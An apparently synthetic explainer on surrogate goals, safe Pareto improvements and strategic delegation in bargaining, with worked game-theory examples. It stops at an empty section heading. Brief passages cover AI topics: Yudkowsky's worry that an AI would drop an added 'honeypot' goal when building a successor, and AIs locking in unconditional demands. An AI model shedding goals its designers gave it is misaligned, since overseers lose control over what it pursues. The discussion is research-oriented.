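# Surrogate goals and modified payoffs for bargaining agents

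## Delegated bargaining and the payoffs an agent is given

People, firms and states often bargain through others. A company sends a lawyer to settle a dispute, a government sends a diplomat, and a trading firm may use software. The party whose interests are at stake is the principal, and whoever or whatever bargains on its behalf is the delegate (some papers say "representative" or "agent"). The obvious objective to give a delegate is the principal's own. A principal that uses a surrogate goal or another modified payoff deliberately gives its delegate a different objective, because it expects to do better that way.

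Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, assume that each principal delegates because it trusts its delegate's strategic abilities. In their running example, two parliaments appoint commissions to handle a territorial dispute. A parliament could order its commission to make one particular demand, or tell it to make whatever demands serve the country best, perhaps with a contract that pays the commissioners in proportion to how well the country does. Much economic research on principals and agents studies delegates who have their own preferences about the result, and the contracts that get them to act in the principal's interest. Oesterheld and Conitzer set that problem aside by assuming that the delegate has no conflicting interests.

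A payoff is a number that represents how much an outcome is worth to someone. True payoffs measure what each outcome is worth to the principal, and assigned payoffs measure what it is worth to the delegate under the objective the principal assigned. The two can differ even when the principal doesn't intend it. For example, a firm might be happy to settle a lawsuit for $900,000 but pay its lawyer only if the settlement exceeds $1 million. A $900,000 settlement would then be worth no more to the lawyer than losing the case.

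### Dividing 100

Two delegates have to divide 100. Each writes down a demand, 60 or 40, without seeing what the other writes. If one asks for 60 and the other for 40, both get what they asked for. If both ask for 40, they split the leftover 20 and end up with 50 each. If both ask for 60, the talks break down and nobody gets anything. Assume for now that both delegates work with their principals' true payoffs. A payoff table sets out the four cases, with the first delegate's payoff first in each pair:

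| | Second asks for 60 | Second asks for 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **First asks for 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **First asks for 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

The pair (0, 0) is the disagreement outcome, which is what each side has if bargaining breaks down. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. All three agreements in the table are Pareto improvements on breakdown, so breakdown is a bargaining failure, in which both sides miss out on something better. No agreement is a Pareto improvement on another, because each divides the full 100 and one side can gain only what the other loses.

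An action strictly dominates another if it gives its player more whatever the other side does, which makes the choice between them easy. Suppose the delegates could also ask for 30, and that they always split any leftover evenly. Against demands of 60, 40 and 30, a delegate who asks for 30 would get 35, 45 and 50 respectively, while one who asks for 40 would get 40, 50 and 55. So 40 strictly dominates 30, and a sensible delegate never asks for 30. Neither 60 nor 40 dominates the other, because asking for 60 is better against an opponent who asks for 40 (60 rather than 50), while asking for 40 is better against an opponent who asks for 60 (40 rather than nothing).

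The standard tool for such cases is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Two of the four cells are equilibria. At (60, 40), the first delegate would drop to 50 by asking for less, and the second would drop to 0 by asking for more. The same holds at (40, 60) with the roles swapped. The even split is not an equilibrium because either delegate could gain 10 by raising its demand to 60, and breakdown is not one because either could get 40 by backing down.

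There is a third equilibrium, in which both delegates randomise. Let *p* be the probability that the other side asks for 60. Asking for 60 then pays 60(1 − *p*) on average, because it pays nothing whenever the demands collide. Asking for 40 pays 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*), which comes to 50 − 10*p*. A delegate is willing to randomise only if the two are equal:

60 − 60*p* = 50 − 10*p*, so *p* = 0.2.

Each delegate asks for 60 one time in five. Both ask for 60 in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, and bargaining then breaks down, wasting the whole 100. Each side's expected payoff is 60 × 0.8 = 48, which is 2 points less than an even split because of these breakdowns.

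### Which equilibrium will the delegates play?

The game has three Nash equilibria, so it has no single predicted outcome. The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not rank them, and game theorists have no generally accepted procedure for choosing among them. This problem, called equilibrium selection, causes most of the difficulty in delegated bargaining.

Symmetry might determine which equilibrium the delegates play. They are in identical positions, so perhaps they should behave identically, which they do only in the mixed equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this argument for a similar game, in which two countries can each claim a desert with oil under it. Each gets −3 if they go to war and 1 if both hold back, while a country that claims the desert unopposed gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Subtracting 40 from every number in the divide-100 table and dividing by ten gives the same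 game, except that breakdown gives each side −4 instead of −3.) In the symmetric equilibrium, each country sends its army with probability 1/4, so the probability of war is 1/16. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that they chose a symmetric game only to keep the example simple, and that real games may well be asymmetric. Some games also have a focal equilibrium, one that stands out to everybody, but many do not. For example, if the first delegate's firm has taken 60 in every deal for ten years, both sides may expect it to do so again.

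Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that even arbitrarily capable agents might make incompatible demands, because they start from different prior beliefs or reason differently when they cannot compute everything.

The principals could try to make a deal themselves, such as tossing a coin between (60, 40) and (40, 60). This is worth 50 to each on average, more than the 48 each gets in the mixed equilibrium. But a principal who thinks the other side's chance of asking for 60 is below one in six expects more than 50 from having its own delegate ask for 60. Both principals can believe this at the same time, in which case neither accepts the coin toss. If the delegates share their principals' optimism, both ask for 60 and get nothing.

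*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes the same obstacle in Chicken, a game in which each of two players wants to dare while the other swerves. If each expects to get its way, no deal looks good to both. Asking the players what they expect doesn't help much, because each has reason to claim that it intends to dare, whatever it believes.

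A sure payment has the same problem. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) compares letting two people play Chicken with giving each of them $5, and argues that the better option depends on how they would have played. If there is 100 to divide, a guaranteed 45 each is better for a principal whose delegate would have got 40, but worse for one whose delegate would have got 60. In the mixed equilibrium, both principals would reject it.

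One way to force the selection is commitment, a binding restriction on one's own later behaviour. If the first delegate locks in a demand of 60 and the second delegate sees this in time, the second does best to ask for 40. The commitment has to be credible, meaning that the other side has good reason to believe it will hold. The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a case in which both sides try to commit. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in 60% before either finds out. Each could promise to back down on discovering a clash, but the agenda notes that an AI might fear that a revocable demand would lead the other side to ask for more, and so keep the unconditional one.

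### A larger share, or a cheaper failure

A principal can have two quite different reasons to give its delegate payoffs other than its own.

A principal that wants more of the 100 can use assigned payoffs as a commitment. If it makes its delegate care little enough about breakdown, asking for 60 becomes the delegate's dominant action, and an opponent who knows this does best to ask for 40. Economists call such moves strategic delegation. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, the first principal's payoff rises from 48 to 60 and the second's falls from 48 to 40, so most of the first principal's gain comes from the second.

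Or the principal may want to make failed bargaining less harmful, while leaving the division of the 100 as it was. The delegate's payoffs matter here because a delegate that knows breakdown is less harmful may bargain more aggressively. Suppose breakdown means a lawsuit that eats up the whole 100, and the principals find a less wasteful way to end failed talks, one that leaves each side with 30. If the delegates know this and work with the true payoffs, asking for 60 is now less risky. The condition for randomising becomes 60 − 30*p* = 50 − 10*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5. Breakdown now happens in 25% of cases instead of 4%, and each principal's expected payoff falls from 48 to 45.

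The principals could keep the less harmful ending but assign their delegates payoffs in which breakdown still counts as 0. The delegates then face the original payoff table, so they have no reason to bargain differently. They still collide in 4% of cases, but each collision now leaves each principal with 30 instead of 0. Each principal's expected payoff rises to 48 + 0.04 × 30 = 49.2.

| Breakdown is worth, to each principal | Breakdown is worth, to each delegate | Chance of asking for 60 | Breakdowns | Expected true payoff |
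|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 30 | 30 | 50% | 25% | 45 |
| 30 | 0 | 20% | 4% | 49.2 |

These figures all assume the mixed equilibrium, which nobody can count on. The gain in the last row requires only that the delegates act as they would have with the original table, which they should, since the two tables are the same to them. If they would have settled on (60, 40), the principals still get (60, 40). If they would have failed to agree, both principals are 30 better off. The principals can therefore approve the change without first agreeing on an equilibrium, the step that blocked the coin toss and the sure payment.

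A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how the sides play a game that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would have played the original. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the method as making conflict less harmful while committing to bargain as if it were just as harmful as before. A surrogate goal applies this method to threats. The principal gives its delegate an extra goal, worthless to the principal, so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the principal values.

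Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, contrast this with committing an agent never to give in to threats, which harms the threatener and so belongs with the attempts to win a larger share. They also compare a surrogate goal with paying a would-be threatener a fixed sum to stay away. The principal would have to estimate how the threatener would otherwise behave in order to set that sum, whereas a surrogate goal requires no such estimate.

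The two aims can't be fully separated in practice. A principal who knows that failure now does little harm may be tempted to have its delegate ask for more from the outset. The second row of the table gives a rough idea of the result.

### Where surrogate goals came from

Economic research on strategic delegation looks for ways to get a larger share of what is bargained over, while work on surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements aims to make failed bargaining less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's web page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the center in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the first post about them in 2017 and coined the term.

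In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann credits Oesterheld with bringing up the idea in conversation. In the post's example, Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist would then threaten to build the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Baumann states that Alice might still hand over her money, but she would not die if the extortionist carried out the threat.

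Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, independently arrived at a similar idea from a different worry. An AI that contains a full description of human values also contains a description of the worst possible outcome by those values, and an extortionist, or an error that flips a sign, could steer towards that outcome. He considered adding a "honeypot" to the AI's goals, a harmless event that the AI would rank as worst of all. He concluded that this would fail as proposed, because the AI would have reason to drop the added goal when it builds a successor. Baumann did not think the problem was insurmountable, since the agent could commit to making no further changes to its goals.

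Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer wrote the formal treatment. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists a short version at the AAMAS conference in 2021, and the full journal article followed in October 2022. In the paper, principals jointly instruct their delegates, whereas in Baumann's examples one threatened party changes its own goals. The paper also introduced the broader term "safe Pareto improvement".

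Later papers pursue the same aim by other means. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) lets the parties keep their original strategies and renegotiate only when those strategies would have led to an inefficient result. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) leave payoffs unchanged and use promises. The players commit to particular actions for each outcome of a game with meaningless tokens, then play that game before acting. Their follow-up on the applicability of safe Pareto improvements also lets players promise to destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or make contracts with outsiders. Oesterheld and colleagues applied the original idea to language models and tried to get an agent to respond to a threat to burn money as it would to a threat of real harm.

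## How a principal can gain by changing its agent's payoffs

Strategic delegation grew out of the observation that a person can gain in bargaining by giving up some freedom of choice. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) with a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is unlikely to work, because it is false. Suppose the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. His claim is now true, and a seller who would rather have $16,000 than keep the house does best to accept that price.

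The forfeit has to exceed the most the buyer could gain by going above $16,000, which is $4,000, so $5,000 is enough. If he stood to lose only $2,000, he would still gain by buying at any price below $18,000, and a seller who knew this would hold out. Schelling (1980) applies the same reasoning to threats in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. If the only available penalty is large enough for one player but too small for the other, only the first can make a convincing threat, and the other loses out.

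A bargaining agent can do the same job as the bet. A board might authorise its buyer to pay up to $16,000 and then be unable to meet again for several months, so that the buyer cannot go higher. Or the agent might be free to choose but have different payoffs from its principal's. Schelling's example is a car insurance company, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

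Both sides may try this at once. Schelling imagines people who bargain by letter and whose offers bind them as soon as they sign. If the buyer signs an offer of $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is still in the post, there is no sale.

Later models turn these stories into a two-stage game. In the first stage, each principal chooses its delegate's assigned payoffs. In the second, the delegates see each other's assigned payoffs and play the game, each trying to maximize its own assigned payoff. The principals then receive their true payoffs from the outcome. Economists solve such a game backwards. They work out how the delegates would play under every pair of assigned payoffs, then look for a pair where neither principal would gain by changing only its own delegate's payoffs.

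A principal can gain by changing its delegate's payoffs only if the change affects how the other delegate acts. Otherwise, a delegate with the principal's true payoffs would already do as well as possible for the principal.

### Managers who compete on quantity

The easiest case to work through involves two firms that compete in a market rather than bargain. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, give each firm an owner, who wants profit, and a manager, who decides how much to produce. Let the price be 130 minus the firms' total output, and let each unit cost 40 to make. If the firms make *q*₁ and *q*₂ units, firm 1's profit is

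(130 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − 40) × *q*₁.

Firm 1's profit is highest at *q*₁ = (90 − *q*₂)/2, so its most profitable output falls as the other firm makes more. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 30 units, the price is 70, and each firm's profit is 30 × 30 = 900.

Now suppose owner 1 pays its manager for a mix of profit and sales revenue, with weight α on profit and 1 − α on sales. Profit is sales minus costs, so the mix comes to sales minus α times costs. The manager therefore behaves as if each unit cost 40α instead of 40. Call this perceived cost *k*₁, and the other manager's *k*₂. Solving for the two managers' best responses gives

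*q*₁ = (130 − 2*k*₁ + *k*₂)/3,

and the same for firm 2 with the subscripts swapped. Each time owner 1 lowers *k*₁ by 3, firm 1 makes 2 more units and firm 2 makes 1 fewer.

If the other manager still maximises profit, owner 1 does best with a perceived cost of 17.5, which means a weight of about 0.44 on profit. Firm 1 then makes 45 units and firm 2 cuts back to 22.5. The price falls to 62.5, so firm 1 earns less per unit than before, but it sells 50% more units and its profit rises to 1,012.5. Firm 2's profit falls to 506.25.

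Owner 1 could not have achieved this by running the firm itself and announcing an output of 45. If firm 2 believed the announcement and made 22.5 units, owner 1 would earn more by making only 33.75. Firm 2 can work this out, so it would have no reason to believe the announcement. A manager's plan to make 45 is credible because the sales incentive makes the manager want to produce that much.

But owner 2 can do the same. Owner 1's best choice is *k*₁ = (110 − *k*₂)/4, and owner 2's is *k*₂ = (110 − *k*₁)/4. Each choice is the best response to the other only when both managers perceive a cost of 22.

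| What the owners reward | Perceived unit costs | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reward only profit | 40, 40 | 30, 30 | 70 | 900, 900 |
| Only owner 1 rewards sales | 17.5, 40 | 45, 22.5 | 62.5 | 1,012.5, 506.25 |
| Both reward sales | 22, 22 | 36, 36 | 58 | 648, 648 |

Both owners would prefer to earn 900 again, but neither can do so alone. An owner who went back to rewarding only profit, while the other manager still perceived a cost of 22, would earn 576 instead of 648. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each owner does better by rewarding sales whatever the other does, yet both earn less than if neither rewarded sales. Customers gain because they get more of the product at a lower price.

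Fershtman and Judd derive this result under fairly restrictive assumptions. Demand is linear and unit costs are constant. Managers are risk-neutral and accept any contract worth at least as much to them as their next best job. Contracts can depend only on the firm's own profit and sales, and each manager knows the other's contract. This last assumption matters a great deal if principals can hide or revise contracts.

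Instead of using incentives, an owner could order its manager to produce a fixed quantity. If the owners knew demand exactly in advance, one of them could order its manager to make 30 units. The other could then gain nothing by manipulating that manager, and would do best to order 30 as well. Both would earn 900, so Fershtman and Judd concede that the sales-incentive equilibrium isn't very convincing in a market without uncertainty. They therefore assume that owners write contracts before they know the state of the market. An owner then wants a manager who can adapt to market conditions, which a fixed order would prevent.

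Owners' incentive to reward managers for sales also depends on the market. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it has no strategic reason to distort its manager's incentives. As the number of firms grows large, the distortion shrinks, and in the limit managers maximise profit. Uncertainty about costs also reduces the distortion, though by less when firms' costs tend to rise and fall together.

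Instead of rewarding sales, an owner could tie its manager's pay to the firm's profit relative to its rival's. John Vickers (1985) showed that an owner would want to do this, according to the summary in Segendorff's *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (1998). In the market above, a manager who maximises the difference between the two firms' profits would make 45 units, the same output that owner 1 got from the best sales incentive. If both managers did this, the price would fall to 40 and neither firm would make a profit.

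### Why price competition reverses the result

When firms choose prices instead of quantities, owners want their managers to be less aggressive. Fershtman and Judd consider two firms whose products are similar but not identical, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of its customers. Each firm wants to raise its price when its rival does. An owner who makes their manager reluctant to cut prices can therefore expect the rival's manager to charge more as well.

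For example, suppose each firm sells 106 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and each unit still costs 40. If both managers maximise profit, they charge 62 and each firm earns 968. In the equilibrium between the owners, each owner puts extra weight on profit and a negative weight on sales, so its manager behaves as if a unit cost 43. Both firms then charge 64 and earn 1,008 each, at their customers' expense.

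An owner who does this alone still gains a little. Its best choice raises its own profit to about 972, while the rival, which can follow the price increase rather than lead it, earns about 1,003.

The reversal comes from how the rival responds. A firm that commits to making more benefits because its rival then makes less, but a firm that commits to charging less is hurt because its rival also charges less. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found the same pattern, with the choice of incentives moving firms towards perfect competition when they compete on quantity and towards collusion when they compete on price.

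A principal needs to know which way the other side will shift in response before it assigns payoffs to its delegate, because making the delegate tougher isn't always an advantage.

### How often some distortion pays

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, prove a much more general result. In almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's true payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player because it changes how opponents play. A family is a way of varying payoffs by degrees, such as putting more or less weight on sales.

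"Some degree" is an important qualification. When the rival manager maximises profit in the quantity example, owner 1 earns 1,012.5 if its own manager perceives a unit cost of 17.5. If the manager perceives a cost of −5, as though each unit made brought in an extra 5, the owner earns 900, the same as with no distortion. A perceived cost below −5 reduces its profit further. Raising the perceived cost to 45 also leaves the owner worse off than no distortion, with a profit of about 844.

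"Almost every" allows for exceptions, such as games in which opponents don't respond at all. The theorem also concerns only what one player gains from distorting its own payoffs. If every player does this, they can all lose, as the two owners do at 648.

Heifetz and colleagues studied evolution rather than contracts. They show that when players with higher true payoffs multiply, the population does not end up consisting of players who maximise those payoffs, because players with some useful distortion of those payoffs do better. This argument relies on opponents responding to the distortion. The journal version, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), also covers players who observe one another's preferences imperfectly, and reaches the weaker conclusion that payoff maximisers need not prevail.

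### Dividing 100 with assigned disagreement payoffs

How the delegate views failure also matters in bargaining. Economists often predict agreements with the Nash bargaining solution, which is distinct from Nash equilibrium. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have if talks failed. Segendorff interprets it as a model of negotiators who fear that talks might break down for some outside reason.

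Let two delegates divide 100, with every extra unit worth the same to each of them. If talks fail, both principals get 0. The principals nevertheless assign their delegates disagreement payoffs of *d*₁ and *d*₂. If the first side receives *x*, the Nash solution maximises

(*x* − *d*₁) × (100 − *x* − *d*₂).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*x* = (100 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

Each side gets its delegate's assigned disagreement payoff, plus half of what remains of the 100 after both disagreement payoffs are subtracted. If both principals assign 0, each side gets 50. If the first assigns 40 and the second assigns 0, 60 remains, so the first side gets 40 + 30 = 70.

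The first principal's delegate acts as though breakdown were worth 40, though the principal wouldn't receive 40 if bargaining failed. The principal loses nothing by this as long as the delegates agree. Fershtman and Judd suggest one way to arrange it. An owner could take a large bond from its manager and contract to return much of it even if bargaining fails. The manager then loses less if bargaining fails, and so negotiates better terms for the firm.

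But if both principals assign 60, no division of 100 can satisfy both delegates. The delegates reach no agreement, and each principal gets its true disagreement payoff of 0.

If the numbers the principals assign add up to exactly 100, the formula gives each side the amount its principal assigned, provided that the delegates accept a deal that is no better for them than breakdown. A principal that raised its number would prevent a deal and get nothing, and one that lowered its number by 10 would lose 5. Neither can gain by changing its number, so 50 against 50 is an equilibrium, and so are 60 against 40 and 90 against 10.

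If the two numbers add up to less than 100, either principal can gain by raising its own, so no such pair is an equilibrium. There are also equilibria in which both principals assign 100 or more and nobody gets anything, because neither can get a positive share by changing only its own number.

Without delegation, the Nash solution predicted a single outcome, an even split. Once principals can choose their delegates' disagreement payoffs, every division is possible again, and so is failure to agree. Choosing these payoffs amounts to making demands, as the delegates did in the original game, so delegation moves the bargaining problem to the choice of payoffs without solving it. If the principals can assign only 60 or 40, their payoffs match the original divide-100 table exactly, so the game has the same three equilibria.

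A principal that chose first, in full view of the other, could settle the matter, but both may try to go first.

### Assigned attitudes to risk

A delegate's attitude to risk also affects the agreement, because a risk-averse delegate will give up more to avoid a breakdown. The Nash solution represents this attitude through the shape of the utility function, which describes how much each amount is worth to the delegate. A concave function, which flattens out as the amount grows, represents risk aversion, and a straight line represents risk neutrality.

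Suppose two delegates are dividing 100, and both get a payoff of 0 if talks fail. The first values an amount *x* at √*x*, while the second is risk-neutral. The Nash bargaining solution maximises √*x* × (100 − *x*), which gives the first side only 33.3. With a risk-neutral delegate, it would have got 50. More generally, if the delegates value their amounts at *x*^*r* and (100 − *x*)^*s*, the first side gets 100*r*/(*r* + *s*). Raising *r* increases this share whatever *s* is, so a principal that can choose any *r* up to 1 should choose 1.

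Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that bargainers can gain by misreporting their preferences. If two bargainers are dividing a single good, have disagreement payoffs of zero and can report only concave utility functions, reporting risk neutrality is a dominant strategy for both, and they split the good equally. A principal choosing a utility function for its delegate faces the same choice as a bargainer deciding which one to report.

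Here the selection problem disappears because the rules limit how far each principal can distort its agent's payoffs. Both principals go to the limit, and their distortions cancel out. The more risk-averse principal benefits, since the Nash solution would otherwise have given it less than half.

*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) extends the analysis to several goods. The players again choose concave, increasing utility functions, along with rules for breaking ties, and the result holds for a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash's. Sobel compares the outcomes with those of a market in which both players have equal incomes and buy at the same prices. Any allocation that this market could produce under the players' true preferences, subject to some technical constraints, is an equilibrium outcome of the game in which they distort those preferences.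 There may be several such allocations.

The limits on which utility functions players can choose matter even with one good. According to Segendorff, Dallas Burtraw showed in 1992 that the game has multiple equilibria if players can choose from a broader class. The principals then have to coordinate, as they do when they choose disagreement payoffs.

### Delegates who can carry out threats

In the divide-100 game, the principals get 0 after a breakdown whatever their delegates are like. Segendorff studies a case in which the delegate's preferences can change what happens when talks fail. Two nations each have one unit of resources. Each divides its unit between something that benefits only itself, such as health care, and something that benefits both, such as cutting carbon emissions. If nation 1 spends *x*₁ on the shared good and nation 2 spends *x*₂, a citizen of nation 1 has the payoff

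*x*₁ + *x*₂ + θ ln(1 − *x*₁),

where θ measures how much she cares about the private good. Left to decide alone, a citizen would have her nation spend 1 − θ on the shared good. One citizen in each nation is the principal, and she may send any citizen, including herself, to negotiate. The delegate gets a flat wage, so the principal can change the assigned payoffs only by choosing someone with different tastes.

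Segendorff compares two levels of authority. Under weak delegation, the principals take back the decision if talks fail, and each spends what she thinks best. Under strong delegation, the delegates decide what their nations do after a breakdown. In both cases the delegates reach the Nash bargaining solution if they can, and their agreement is binding. If both principals have θ = 0.2, the results are as follows:

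| | Delegates' θ | Each nation's spending on the shared good | Each principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | – | 0.80 | 1.2781 |
| Principals negotiate in person | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.3395 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.3268 |
| Strong delegation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.2227 |

Strong delegation leaves both principals worse off than if nobody had negotiated. The ranking is the same in a second example, in which the principals have different tastes.

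Suppose that only one principal sends a delegate with θ = 0.5 and full authority, while the other negotiates in person. If talks fail, this delegate will spend only 0.5 on the shared good, and this threat is credible because he prefers to spend that amount. The other side therefore has more to lose from a breakdown. Under the Nash solution, the first nation spends about 0.69 and the second about 0.92. The first principal's payoff rises from 1.34 to about 1.38, while the second's falls to about 1.10. The second principal can raise her payoff to 1.22 by sending a similar delegate, which also lowers the first's to 1.22.

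A delegate who cares more about the private good also has a more concave utility function, which weakens his bargaining position for the same reasons risk aversion does. Segendorff finds that two other effects outweigh this one: the threat lowers the other delegate's payoff if bargaining fails, and this delegate places a higher value on what he keeps.

Under weak delegation, the principals cannot create this threat. Each can guarantee an agreement at least as good as no negotiation by negotiating in person, so in equilibrium both do better than without talks. But at least one of them does worse than if both had negotiated in person. Under strong delegation, the finding that both do worse than without talks holds when the equilibrium involves no randomising and the principals do not choose the most extreme delegates available. The model also relies on the particular payoff function above.

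In a second essay, Segendorff lets the principals choose both the delegate and how much power he has to decide what happens if negotiations break down. In equilibrium, they pick delegates who care relatively little about the shared good and give them full power (strong delegation). Each principal gains by doing so whatever the other does, but the result can again be worse for both than no negotiation.

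Principals can do better when they can write more elaborate contracts. Segendorff cites a 1991 article by Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai in which each principal designs a payment scheme instead of choosing a delegate who is paid a flat wage. If the class of possible contracts is broad enough, the principals can make any cooperative outcome of the original game the only equilibrium between their delegates.

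## Visibility, renegotiation and the agent's own interests

Strategic delegation works in the models above because the other side can see the delegate's assigned payoffs, the principal cannot change them later, and the delegate pursues them faithfully. Real bargaining often lacks at least one of these conditions. An ultimatum game shows how much delegation depends on each.

In this game, a proposer offers a responder part of 100, in whole units. They divide the 100 that way if she accepts, and both get nothing if she refuses. A responder who cares only about her own payoff will accept an offer of 1, because refusing would leave her with 0. The proposer knows this, so he offers 1 and keeps 99.

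Now suppose the responder sends a delegate whose contract pays it a fee of 2 if it obtains at least 80, and nothing otherwise. The delegate would earn nothing from a lower offer whether it accepted or refused. Assume that it refuses, perhaps because closing a deal takes some work. A proposer who has read the contract can offer 80 and keep 20, or offer less and get nothing, so he offers 80. The responder has 78 left after paying the fee, compared with 1 if she had negotiated in person.

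### If the proposer cannot see the contract

Suppose the proposer knows that he faces a delegate but cannot read its contract. It could be the tough contract just described, or a lenient one that gives the delegate its fee for any deal at all. Let *q* be the probability he assigns to the tough contract. Offering 80 leaves him with 20 for certain. Offering 1 leaves him with 99 if the contract is lenient and nothing if it is tough, which is worth 99(1 − *q*) on average. He offers 80 only if

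20 ≥ 99(1 − *q*), so *q* ≥ 79/99, or about 80%.

A smaller demand can succeed even when the proposer is less sure that the responder is tough. If the tough contract requires *d* instead of 80, the condition becomes *q* ≥ (*d* − 1)/99. A responder can still get about 50 if the proposer thinks there is only a 50% chance that it is tough.

Telling the proposer that the contract is tough doesn't help, since a responder with a lenient contract would say the same. His offer therefore depends on which contract he expects. If he expects a tough one, he offers 80, and the responder benefits from having hired the delegate. If he expects a lenient one, he offers 1. A tough delegate would refuse this and leave the responder with nothing, so she does better to negotiate in person.

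Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether hidden contracts can commit a player. He found that they cannot change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes when everybody knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and delegate, such as getting the delegate to work hard, and when the two have the same preferences over income and effort.

The ultimatum game is an awkward case for this theorem because it has many Nash equilibria even without delegates. In one of them, the responder plans to refuse anything below 80 and the proposer offers 80. Neither could gain by changing only their own strategy. Game theorists usually dismiss this equilibrium because the responder would not refuse 79 if offered it. They require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best choice even at points the game never reaches. A hidden delegate could make the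 refusal believable without adding any new Nash equilibrium outcome.

The theorem is more restrictive when a game has only one Nash equilibrium, like the market in which two firms choose quantities. With visible contracts, both owners rewarded sales, and each firm made 36 units and earned 648. If contracts are hidden, an owner can go back to rewarding only profit without the rival seeing the change and producing more. The rival still makes 36 units, so the owner's firm can cut its output to 27 and earn 729. Both owners have this incentive, and only the original outcome is stable, with each firm making 30 units and earning 900. Hiding contracts therefore makes both owners better off. When firms compete on price, hiding contracts makes both owners worse off, because each firm's profit falls from 1,008 back to 968.

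Katz adds that his two conditions typically don't hold in practice. A principal may include contract terms purely to motivate the delegate or to share risk, and these terms can also commit the delegate in its dealings with others. For example, a client might give her lawyer a third of any settlement to make him work harder. The other side can guess at this arrangement without seeing the contract, and can also guess that the lawyer would rather settle early than work for months for a slightly larger sum. Such a commitment can easily hurt the client.

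### What the decision to hire reveals

A proposer who cannot read the contract may still learn something from the responder's decision to hire a delegate. In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, Koçkesen and Ok (2002) study an ultimatum game in which the proposer can offer the responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and the responder can pay to hire a delegate. Their tough contract rewards the delegate for refusing the $1 offer as well as for accepting the $5 offer, so the delegate gains by refusing $1.

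The game has equilibria in which the responder doesn't hire a delegate, because the proposer would assume that any delegate had a lenient contract. It also has equilibria in which she hires one, gives it the tough contract at least four times in five, and receives $5. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the equilibria without a delegate rest on an unreasonable belief. A responder who expected a low offer could have accepted it herself and saved the cost of hiring. In the divide-100 version, a lenient delegate that accepted an offer of 1 would leave her with −1 after its fee. A proposer who unexpectedly meets a delegate should therefore conclude that its contract is tough.

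This reasoning is a form of forward induction, in which players treat a surprising move as evidence of intent rather than as a mistake. Koçkesen and Ok use a version of it to prove a result for finite games in which two players take turns and see every earlier move. Only one player can hire a delegate, the other can see whether she has done so, and nobody can renegotiate the contract. Suppose the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the player who can delegate gets more than she would by playing the game herself, and the other player's strategy is sensible at every point. If hiring is cheap enough, she will hire a delegate and gain from it in every equilibrium that meets Koçkesen and Ok's standard for reasonable beliefs.

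The result depends heavily on that standard, because without it, equilibria in which she doesn't hire survive. Koçkesen and Ok also mention a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues on a well-known game of this type, which found mixed evidence that people reason by forward induction. The result is less clear-cut if both sides can delegate. Koçkesen found that the ultimatum game then has an equilibrium in which both players randomise over whether to hire anyone.

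Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also describe situations in which a player benefits from hidden delegation even though they could play in person. The benefit depends partly on whether the player pays the delegate by results or gives it a strategy to follow, whether the players meet repeatedly, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation.

Even a small chance that the proposer will see the responder's contract can make it worthwhile for her to hire a tough delegate. Suppose he sees it with probability *r*. In the worst case for her, he assumes that any contract he can't see is lenient and offers 1, which her delegate refuses. She then expects 78*r* from hiring the delegate, compared with 1 from negotiating in person, so hiring is better for her if *r* is above 1/78, or about 1.3%. A proposer who works this out should expect a tough contract even when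 he can't see it, and offer 80.

### Rewriting the contract after a low offer

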